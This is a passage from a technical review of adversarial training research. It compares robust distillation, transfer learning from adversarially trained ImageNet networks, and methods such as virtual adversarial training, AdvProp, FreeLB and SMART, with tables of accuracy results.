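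| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

Distillation improved all three measures on three of the benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy was larger than the variation between runs. De Palma selected teachers by how well their students did on the test images. This gave distillation an advantage over training without a teacher, so the true gains may be slightly smaller.

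In single runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, robust and standard teachers both raised the student's standard accuracy by about two points, but only the robust teacher also raised certified accuracy; the standard teacher lowered it by about a point. The student had 79.51% standard and 63.50% certified accuracy without a teacher, 81.55% and 64.60% with a robust teacher, and 81.48% and 62.52% with a standard teacher. Maroto and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary adversarial training.

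The student gets useful features from its teacher, but its guarantees come from the interval-based training. On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 64.4% for the student and only 1.2% for the teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture was about four points better than the usual one on both standard and robust accuracy, but its student was a point worse on both standard and certified accuracy. De Palma trained that teacher for fewer passes over the data, so this single comparison doesn't settle whether stronger teachers help.

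Provable robustness still substantially reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 is 6.7 points less accurate on ordinary images than its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture and 88.23% standard accuracy. The gap with a normally trained network is probably larger. Hou and Liu's WideResNet, whose robustness was not proven, lost only 2.15 points at the same perturbation budget.

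### Distillation with fewer examples

All these comparisons use full training sets, so they can't show whether distillation reaches a given accuracy with fewer examples. Two smaller results are relevant to that question.

Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary distillation to train a MobileNetV2 student from a robust teacher, with and without random cropping and flipping, which produce more versions of each picture. Using both raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, but its standard accuracy by only one point. A student apparently has to be trained on the teacher's outputs on many different inputs to inherit robustness. The student learns only from those outputs, not from labels, so unlabelled pictures might work as well.

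Lee and Chung continued one student's training on only the 4,839 pictures with transferable attacks. Its robust accuracy was 44.00%, compared with 44.42% for training on all 50,000, while its standard accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%. But the student had already trained on the full set for 90 of its 200 passes, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a student would learn from the 4,839 pictures alone.

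A fair test would train the students, the teacher and ordinary networks on the same small subsets, since the teacher's labelled images count towards the total data used.

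## Transfer from robust models to new tasks with few labels

Labels are easier to count fairly in transfer learning than in distillation, because a standard and a robust source network can learn from the same 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures and then from the same labelled pictures of the new task. If the robust source gives higher accuracy on that task, extra labels can't be the reason. Two teams made this comparison in 2020. Salman and colleagues used all the training pictures of each new task, while Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, also trained on small subsets.

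### Twelve new tasks with all their labels

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained each network normally and also adversarially, with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or about 150,000 values, so a budget of 3 is enough to change every value by about 2 steps out of 255.

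They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the architecture, training settings and budget using one set of random seeds, then averaged ten runs with other seeds, so that a lucky run could not affect both the choice and the reported result. The table shows standard accuracy for the standard source, then for the robust one. The last column, taken from their detailed results, compares only ResNet-50 networks, using the best of the nine budgets.

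| New task | Training pictures | Fixed features | Full retraining | Fixed features, ResNet-50 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 81.29% / 95.50% | 97.72% / 98.70% | 79.61% / 94.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 60.08% / 81.16% | 86.20% / 89.22% | 57.94% / 79.43% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 38.52% / 44.24% | 86.19% / 86.26% | 37.27% / 41.83% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 44.54% / 51.35% | 91.37% / 91.37% | 44.52% / 47.28% |
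| Food | 75,750 | 65.73% / 69.32% | 88.61% / 89.10% | 65.49% / 65.95% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 19,850 | 56.02% / 58.80% | 63.90% / 64.97% | 54.69% / 54.82% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 3,030 | 90.01% / 92.54% | 94.85% / 95.67% | 88.95% / 91.07% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 15,420 | 82.87% / 85.16% | 86.54% / 87.92% | 82.21% / 82.51% |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 32,677 | 48.40% / 50.75% | 75.90% / 76.41% | 48.35% / 49.19% |
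| Textures (DTD) | 3,760 | 70.32% / 70.38% | 76.11% / 77.05% | 68.14% / 70.21% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 91.83% / 92.05% | 97.13% / 96.94% | 91.28% / 91.26% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 91.92% / 92.08% | 94.43% / 94.36% | 90.92% / 91.27% |

With fixed features, the robust source model scores higher than the standard one on all 12 datasets, but the gain ranges from 21 points on CIFAR-100 to almost nothing on textures, flowers and pets. Full retraining shrinks the gains. The robust model still makes over 40% fewer errors on CIFAR-10, but the two models are within 0.2 points of each other on aircraft, cars, flowers and pets.

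Many of the smaller gains depend on the widest network. On Food, its fixed features reached 65.04% accuracy after normal training and 69.26% after robust training with a budget of 0.01, which, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a step. None of the other three networks gained half a point on Food at any budget. On CIFAR-10, the same budget raised the widest network's accuracy by ten points but changed the others' by less than three. Salman and colleagues report using the same training recipe throughout, but a flaw in the widest standard network would explain these gains better than robustness does. Such a flaw would also undermine their finding that standard networks stop benefiting from greater width while robust networks continue to improve.

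The ResNet-50 column does not have this problem. The large gains on the CIFAR benchmarks remain, as do gains of two to five points on aircraft, cars, textures and Caltech-101. The difference is less than one point on the other six datasets.

Salman and colleagues also used robust ResNet-50 networks as starting points for systems that locate or outline objects. The best robust network beat the standard one on every task. But at locating objects in the COCO photographs, a standard ResNet-50 from a different code release did slightly better than the best robust network. The detection software's default settings had been tuned for that release.

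### Why source accuracy still matters

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Robust networks seem to contradict this, because they are less accurate on ImageNet yet can transfer better. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that robust training increases robustness but lowers accuracy.

To test this, they trained six other architectures with the same ℓ2 budget of 3 and retrained them fully on several new tasks. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

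| Architecture | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% / 66.12% | 97.84% / 98.67% | 94.55% / 91.85% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% / 65.92% | 97.47% / 98.22% | 94.26% / 91.46% |
| VGG-16 | 73.66% / 56.78% | 96.08% / 97.27% | 92.63% / 88.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 65.26% / 50.05% | 95.86% / 96.91% | 89.78% / 85.63% |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% / 42.87% | 95.82% / 96.23% | 88.59% / 80.92% |
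| MNASNet | 60.97% / 41.03% | 95.55% / 95.99% | 82.69% / 64.90% |

Among the robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the six architectures explains 97% of the variation, compared with 79% for the standard networks. The sample is small and the architectures differ in many ways, but the result suggests that robust networks transfer well despite the accuracy they lose on ImageNet. A robust network that lost less accuracy should therefore transfer even better.

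In the same experiment, with a budget of 3, all six robust networks beat their standard versions on both CIFAR benchmarks but do worse on pets, flowers, cars and Caltech-256. For those last four tasks, a robust source helps only at a much smaller budget, if at all.

### How many labels a robust source saves

The largest gains in Salman and colleagues' study are on the CIFAR benchmarks, which have 50,000 labelled pictures each, so the study provides little evidence about tasks with few labels. Utrera and colleagues tested such tasks directly, using four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet: a standard network, one with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and two with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The standard network had 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 network had 57.90%.

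They retrained the last layer of each network, along with zero, one, three or nine of the blocks before it. They used only unaltered pictures, in random subsets of 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 25,600, as well as the full set. They report producing 14,400 networks, though the repetitions listed in their appendix add up to about 12,600.

Besides the CIFAR benchmarks, the new tasks were house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table compares the standard source with the robust ℓ2 source when three blocks are retrained. The last column gives an estimate, interpolated between the tested sizes, of how many labels the standard source would need to match the accuracy the robust source reaches with 1,600.

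| New task | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels | 6,400 labels | All labels | Standard source's equivalent of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.49% / 51.89% | 66.84% / 71.65% | 79.74% / 83.76% | 87.28% / 90.91% | 95.36% / 95.86% | 3,200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.97% / 8.54% | 18.57% / 21.74% | 37.88% / 45.64% | 62.26% / 66.10% | 78.49% / 79.24% | 2,400 |
| House numbers | 23.50% / 37.90% | 37.30% / 61.97% | 62.14% / 77.84% | 82.63% / 90.46% | 95.33% / 96.02% | 4,300 |
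| Digits | 68.69% / 83.83% | 88.09% / 94.28% | 94.47% / 97.13% | 97.34% / 98.73% | 99.19% / 99.42% | 5,500 |
| Japanese characters | 34.29% / 51.76% | 52.45% / 71.65% | 74.06% / 84.95% | 86.70% / 93.61% | 98.07% / 98.35% | 5,100 |
| Clothing | 66.11% / 71.80% | 78.80% / 82.09% | 85.39% / 87.58% | 89.63% / 90.73% | 94.51% / 94.72% | 2,900 |

At this size, the robust source model needs about a third fewer labels than the standard one on CIFAR-100, 50% fewer on CIFAR-10, and 60% to 70% fewer on the digits and characters. The reduction can be even larger on house numbers, where the robust model reaches 61.97% accuracy with 400 labels and the standard model needs 1,600 to reach 62.14%.

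The gains aren't always largest with the fewest labels. With 100 CIFAR-100 images, one per class, both source models do badly and the difference is only 0.6 points. It grows to 7.8 points at 1,600 images and falls below one point with the full training set. On clothing images, the standard source model is 0.2 points ahead with 25,600 labels.

With enough labels, transfer stops helping. A network trained from scratch on all the house-number images reached 96.53% accuracy, half a percentage point higher than transfer from the robust model, and training from scratch was also more accurate on digits and Japanese characters. However, these transfer runs adjusted only part of the network, while training from scratch adjusts all of it.

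These results support the by-product claim, but Utrera and colleagues used the same learning rate and schedule for every source network. Settings that suit one kind of network may not suit the other, and they don't report tuning these settings separately for the standard network.

### The cost of training the source

Robust source models reduce the number of labels needed on the new task, but they take more computation to train. Utrera and colleagues trained theirs with twenty steps of PGD, so each weight update took about 21 gradient computations instead of one. They write in their appendix that adversarial training with k steps is "k orders of magnitude more expensive", but their reasoning implies a factor of about k. Retraining on the new task takes the same amount of computation for robust and standard source models.

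Robust training that used less compute still gave most of the transfer benefit. A source model trained with single-step attacks, which roughly double the training compute, transferred only slightly worse than one trained with twenty-step attacks. A source model trained with random noise instead of attacks also beat the standard one, but by much less. Its ImageNet accuracy was 74.02%, only about two points below the standard model's, so part of the transfer benefit is possible without attacks or a large loss of accuracy on the original task.

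Few people would train an ImageNet network with 21 times the usual compute to save 1,600 labels on one task. But the same network can be reused for many tasks, and both teams used or released networks that anyone can download.

### Picture resolution

Utrera and colleagues' six new tasks all use pictures of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels, which they enlarged to suit the ImageNet networks. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that enlarging such small pictures favours robust sources. They shrank the pictures in all 12 of their datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer. The table shows some results for ResNet-50 with fixed features, first for the standard source and then for the source with a budget of 3.

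| New task | Original pictures | Shrunk pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% / 87.43% | 56.55% / 78.86% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% / 75.42% | 42.73% / 59.79% |
| Flowers | 91.28% / 86.49% | 66.65% / 78.31% |
| Food | 65.49% / 58.90% | 36.46% / 46.45% |
| Pets | 90.92% / 82.54% | 53.98% / 69.43% |

Training the source model with a budget of 3 lowers accuracy on all five tasks with the original pictures, but raises it by 10 to 22 points with the shrunk pictures. With full retraining, the gains on shrunk pictures are much smaller, for example 3.7 points on Caltech-101, and accuracy on pets drops slightly.

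Salman and colleagues attribute this to how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose that two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount δ. A standard network can learn to use that pixel, but a network trained to ignore any change up to ε can't if δ is smaller than ε. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 224 pixels per side makes such differences bigger. Each pixel becomes about 49 similar ones, so the Euclidean distance between two pictures grows about sevenfold. A budget of 3 on the enlarged picture therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

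A loss of fine texture could also explain the result. Shrinking images removes texture that standard networks rely on, while robust networks may already depend more on coarse patterns. Utrera and colleagues found that robust networks had a 4.6-point advantage on Caltech-101 both when they lowered the resolution and when they filtered out the finest detail.

The savings measured on small pictures may not carry over to detailed photographs. In Salman and colleagues' study, the full-size datasets with the fewest labels are flowers, Caltech-101, pets and textures. With ResNet-50 and fixed features, the best robust source model gained about two points on Caltech-101 and textures and almost nothing on flowers and pets. Because these datasets also differ in content, a proper test would vary the number of labels within one dataset of detailed photographs.

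### Which tasks favour larger budgets

The two teams appear to disagree about CIFAR. Salman and colleagues found that budgets of 1 to 3 worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while budgets about ten times smaller worked best on most of their other datasets. Utrera and colleagues found that the best budgets were smaller for the CIFAR benchmarks than for their other tasks.

The findings are compatible because the two papers compared CIFAR with different tasks. Salman and colleagues used detailed photographs, in which small features can distinguish two bird species or car models. Utrera and colleagues used digits, characters and clothing, for which large outlines are usually enough. The results suggest that the smallest budgets work best for detailed photographs, medium ones for CIFAR and the largest for simple shapes.

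The differences between the two ℓ∞ sources fit this order. In Utrera and colleagues' experiments with 1,600 labels, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.49% to 40.82% but raised it on Japanese characters from 83.66% to 85.52%. Salman and colleagues tested ℓ∞ sources separately and also found that ResNet-50 did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 than at 4/255.

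Utrera and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each dataset resembles ImageNet. In their account, a large budget destroys fine features that are useful on ImageNet and similar datasets such as CIFAR, and that matter less for recognizing digits. But pets, flowers and birds also resemble ImageNet pictures, so neither study can separate the effect of similarity from the effect of detail.

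### Shape, human-like features and similarity between networks

Utrera and colleagues also argue that robust networks transfer well because they recognise shapes more than textures. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep their shapes but take their textures from paintings. Without retraining, the robust network classified 20.1% of these pictures correctly, compared with 11.4% for the standard network. After retraining on stylised pictures, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. The paper is inconsistent about whether this retraining covered only the last layer or three blocks as well.

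This is good evidence that robust networks depend less on texture, but it doesn't show that they transfer better for that reason. Salman and colleagues tested this with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages the use of texture without any adversarial attacks. These networks transferred worse than robust ones on every dataset tested, so relying less on texture is not enough to produce the gains.

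Another explanation is that robust features resemble those that people use. To examine this, Utrera and colleagues retrained both sources on 3,200 CIFAR-10 pictures and asked which training pictures most affected each prediction. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence}=-\nabla L(x_{\text{train}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{\text{test}}).$$

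The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The most influential training picture belonged to the same class as the test picture in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard network. The robust network's most influential picture also often looked similar to the test picture. For a blue car, it was another blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck.

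The difference is much larger than the difference in accuracy, which was about four points. But pictures in the same class don't necessarily look alike to a person, and a network could group pictures by class without using human-like features. The experiment shows how the robust network's features are organised, but not whether that organisation causes the better transfer.

If robust training leads networks to a common set of useful features, different robust networks should resemble one another. Jones and colleagues proposed this in 2022, after finding that robust ImageNet networks with different architectures have very similar features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the idea with four measures of similarity instead of one. On ImageNet, all four showed features becoming more similar as robustness increased. On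 CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the only measure to show a significant increase was one that compares which ten pictures lie closest to a given picture in each network's features.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, robust networks' predictions agreed less often as the perturbation budget grew. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer and found that retraining it made the predictions more alike. Fixed-feature transfer replaces this layer, so the disagreement need not affect it. However, similar features are not necessarily better, and on CIFAR-10 the features did not clearly become more similar.

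### Studies in which the robust source did worse

The strongest contrary result predates both 2020 studies. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) retrained the last layer of standard and ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50 networks and found that the robust networks were less accurate on both CIFAR benchmarks. The table compares this result with Salman and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiment, which also used a ResNet-50 with fixed features.

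| Study and source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, standard | 90.49% | 72.84% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, robust at 5/255 | 88.33% | 68.88% |
| Salman and colleagues, standard | 78.16% | 55.57% |
| Salman and colleagues, robust at 4/255 | 93.35% | 77.17% |

Utrera and colleagues suggest that the type of budget explains the difference, since their best source used the ℓ2 norm. That can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found large gains with ℓ∞ sources too. Between the studies, the standard networks' results differ by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100, which is more than the robust networks' results differ. Salman and colleagues' standard result may therefore be unusually low.

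Several differences in training could be responsible. Salman and colleagues trained on random crops of the small pictures and let the feature normalisation statistics adapt to the new task. Shafahi and colleagues trained their robust source model with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. No experiment in either paper isolates the effects of these differences.

Compared with the better standard result, Salman and colleagues' robust network would still be ahead by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100, instead of 15.2 and 21.6. This comparison mixes two training setups, but it suggests that starting from a robust network can help, though by less than the largest published gains. With full retraining, the standard networks are much stronger, so the gains are small.

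Shafahi and colleagues also tried source models trained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet. Retraining the last layer for CIFAR-10 gave 83.05% accuracy with a standard source model and 72.05% with a robust one. Robust training had lowered the source model's own accuracy from 78.84% to 59.87%. If accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately, as Salman and colleagues propose, a loss this large could outweigh any benefit of robust features. The positive results all come from source models trained on ImageNet, which is much larger.

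Both 2020 studies compared robust networks with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Many image networks now start from self-supervised pretraining on unlabeled images, and neither study shows whether a robust classifier would also beat those networks.

### Whether robustness itself carries over

Retraining a robust network on a new task can improve accuracy there without making the new network robust. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy and robustness after several kinds of retraining, all on unaltered pictures. The datasets included CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, a set of scene photographs. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

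| Robust source and new task | Last layer only | Full retraining | Last layer, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
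| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 source, full retraining raises standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 23 points but removes almost all robustness. With the ImageNet source, it raises both accuracy and robustness. Robustness also depends on the new task. Fixed ImageNet features keep nearly all their robustness on Intel Image but little on CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues found some of the largest accuracy gains. Better accuracy on a new task therefore doesn't show that robustness has carried over.

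Nern and colleagues prove a condition under which a network with fixed features is robust on a given picture. Let g(x) be the features, f_j(x) the score of class j and W_j the last layer's weights for that class. If the network predicts class y, no permitted alteration δ can change its answer as long as

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\ \le\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 5 and 2, and the difference between the classes' weight vectors has length 1.5. The gap of 3 between the scores, divided by 1.5, is 2, so the answer is safe if no attack can move the features by more than 2. An answer can also withstand attack without meeting this condition. On Intel Image with the ImageNet source, the condition held for 56.2% of the pictures, while 85.3% were correctly classified under attack.

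The condition also helps explain the failures on small pictures. On average, the strongest attacks moved the features learned on ImageNet by 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, but by 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The features are stable mainly on pictures like those used to train them. A user could compute this average without labels before choosing a source.

Shafahi and colleagues tried to keep robustness while retraining the whole network. They added a penalty for moving away from the source's features:

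$$L(\text{prediction},y)+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\text{source}}(x)\|_2.$$

This is a form of distillation with the robust source model as teacher. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, retraining only the last layer gave 72.05% standard and 17.70% robust accuracy. A moderate penalty (λ = 0.005) raised standard accuracy to 79.35% with almost no loss of robustness (17.61%). With almost no penalty, standard accuracy reached 89.07%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. Retraining only the last layer of the standard source model gave 83.05% standard accuracy, so the moderate penalty recovered only part of the standard accuracy lost by using a robust source.

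Resistance to ordinary image damage is different from adversarial robustness. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, retrained four of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 networks to detect objects and label the regions of a scene, then tested them on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Networks trained with larger adversarial budgets scored lower on undamaged pictures but lost a smaller share of their score under corruption.

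Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness carry over to these tasks. Their results are more mixed, because the relative loss shrank as the adversarial budget grew. But a model with a smaller relative loss can still score lower on damaged pictures. For example, a score that falls from 30 to 20 loses a third, while one that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40% but remains higher. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer large budgets for this purpose.

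The best method for making a classifier robust to attacks depends on how many labels are available. Shafahi and colleagues compared three ways of making a robust CIFAR-100 classifier: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial retraining of a robust ImageNet network, and retraining only that network's last layer on unaltered images. With very few images per class, last-layer retraining had the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial retraining became more robust than last-layer retraining, but it still had lower standard accuracy and took about three times as long. Robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction in the models of Schmidt and colleagues, and more demonstrations in Kumano's linear transformers, so reusing robust features should help most when labels are scarce.

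## Adversarial perturbations used to raise ordinary accuracy

Robust training on ImageNet can improve accuracy on a later task, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. Other methods use adversarial perturbations to raise standard accuracy on the task being trained on, and robustness is at most a side effect. The best-known of these methods date from 2017 to 2020.

### Virtual adversarial training

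Ordinary adversarial training needs the label of every picture, because the attack is designed to increase the loss on that label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement so that a network could also learn from unlabelled pictures. They search for the small change that most alters the network's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

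The method minimises

$$\ell(\theta)+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D\big[p(y\mid x_i,\hat\theta),\ p(y\mid x_i+r_i,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled pictures. The second is an average over all N pictures, labelled or not. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and r_i is the alteration of ℓ2 length at most ε that makes D largest. Training treats the current weights θ̂ as fixed, so it moves the prediction for the altered picture towards the original prediction. TRADES and the consistency training in robust self-training later used a similar penalty.

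The attack can't simply follow the gradient from the original picture. D is zero there, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero too. For small alterations, however,

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top H r,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D. The most harmful direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues approximate it by power iteration, which starts from a random direction d, multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1.

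Suppose a picture has only two values, and the prediction is ten times as sensitive to the first as to the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying a random starting direction of (0.6, 0.8) by H gives (6, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.99, 0.13), so the direction now points almost entirely towards the first value. For real pictures H is too large to compute, but the gradient of D, taken a tiny step from the picture along d, gives the same direction as multiplying d by H. One iteration was enough in practice, and the method takes at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

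### Accuracy with few labels

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with the same penalty but random perturbation directions, to test whether the direction matters. The table gives standard accuracy, converted from their error rates. They didn't report results for ordinary training with few labels.

| Task | Labels | Ordinary training | Random directions | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
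| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 98.89% | 99.16% | 99.36% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | – | 98.42% | 98.73% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | – | 93.19% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 93.33% | 93.70% | 94.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 81.44% | 85.13% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | – | 91.59% | 93.17% |

Adversarial directions do better than random ones in every row, and the difference is largest with 100 labelled digits. With all the labels, random directions provide 57% of the gain on digits and 43% on CIFAR-10.

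In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) supplied the missing baseline by training the same architecture on the labelled pictures alone. They gave this baseline and each semi-supervised method 1,000 tuning trials. Virtual adversarial training raised accuracy over the baseline from 79.74% to 86.14% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and from 87.17% to 94.37% with 1,000 house-number labels. Because both had the same labels and equal tuning, this is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations can improve sample efficiency when unlabelled pictures are plentiful.

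The reported label counts are too low because they leave out the labelled pictures used for tuning, roughly 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 7,300 for house numbers, which is more than the labelled training sets contained. Oliver and colleagues also found that methods of this kind can lose much of their benefit when the unlabelled pictures come from other classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels reached 87.91% accuracy, about a point more than the best variant of virtual adversarial training, although it also relied on ImageNet's labels.

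### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Miyato and colleagues used small pictures. On ImageNet, earlier attempts to train on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures had lowered accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. This step, found in many networks, subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of pictures and divides by its standard deviation. After training, the network uses running averages of these two values collected during training.

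If a feature averages 1 on ordinary pictures and 3 on attacked ones, a mixed batch has an average of 2. Subtracting 2 moves the ordinary pictures to −1 instead of 0, so the shared average fits neither group. Their method, AdvProp, therefore keeps a main set of normalisation layers for ordinary pictures and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Each training update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of ordinary pictures and attack them, using the network with its auxiliary normalisation.
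2. Compute the loss on the ordinary pictures with the main normalisation.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures with the auxiliary normalisation.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights, which are otherwise shared.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, so the final network is no larger than a normal one.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The EfficientNets run from B0, the smallest, to B7. The middle column shows the ablation, which uses one set of normalisation layers for both clean and adversarial images. Some entries are calculated from the differences that Xie and colleagues report.

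| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Mixed training raises the ResNets' accuracy with separate normalisation but lowers it with shared normalisation. The choice makes little difference for EfficientNet-B7, which gains 0.7 points with separate normalisation and 0.6 with shared. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks represent ordinary and adversarial pictures more similarly. Consistent with this, switching a trained network from its main to its auxiliary normalisation lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7. Size can't fully explain the difference, because the large ResNet-200 still loses accuracy with shared normalisation.

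The gains from AdvProp grow with network size. When each network is trained with the perturbation budget that suits it best, the gain is at most 0.4 percentage points for EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. Small networks do better with weak attacks. B0 reaches 77.6% at a budget of 1/255 but falls slightly below ordinary training at 4/255. B8, a still larger network, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best ImageNet result without extra data. The best model in Bunzel's survey has since reached 91.0%.

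AdvProp helps more on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often get wrong, it raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. Mixed training with shared normalisation reached 40.4%, so separate normalisation helps here even for the largest networks.

These gains take much more computation, because each update with a five-step attack needs about seven gradient computations instead of one. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut the method to 15 passes over the data to match the computation of ordinary training, accuracy fell sharply, to 66.8%. The paper proposes a version that needs less computation and is meant to keep the benefit.

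### Perturbing word embeddings

An attacker can't make a slight change to a word the way they can to a pixel. But language models first convert each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training can perturb those numbers instead. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real sentence, but that doesn't matter if the aim is only to improve accuracy.

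*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied this to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns a specific task from labelled examples. The method starts from a random perturbation of the embeddings and takes two or three gradient steps that increase the loss. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's weights. FreeLB averages these weight gradients from all the steps and updates the weights once.

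The main test was GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a model from 2018, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of an ensemble of the larger RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT-base improved from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, but it became slightly worse at recognising paraphrases.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) perturbed embeddings and, like TRADES, penalized the resulting changes in predictions. A second penalty kept each update from moving the predictions far from those of earlier versions of the model. The method helped most on small datasets. BERT-base improved from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000.

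A more direct test of sample efficiency gave smaller gains. Jiang and colleagues took a model already trained on several language tasks and fine-tuned it on parts of SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset. SMART raised accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7% with 549 labelled examples, from 85.2% to 86.0% with 5,493, and from 91.5% to 91.6% with all 549,367. BERT without the earlier multi-task training reached only 52.5% with 549 examples, so the multi-task training mattered far more than SMART did.

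### Budgets and robustness

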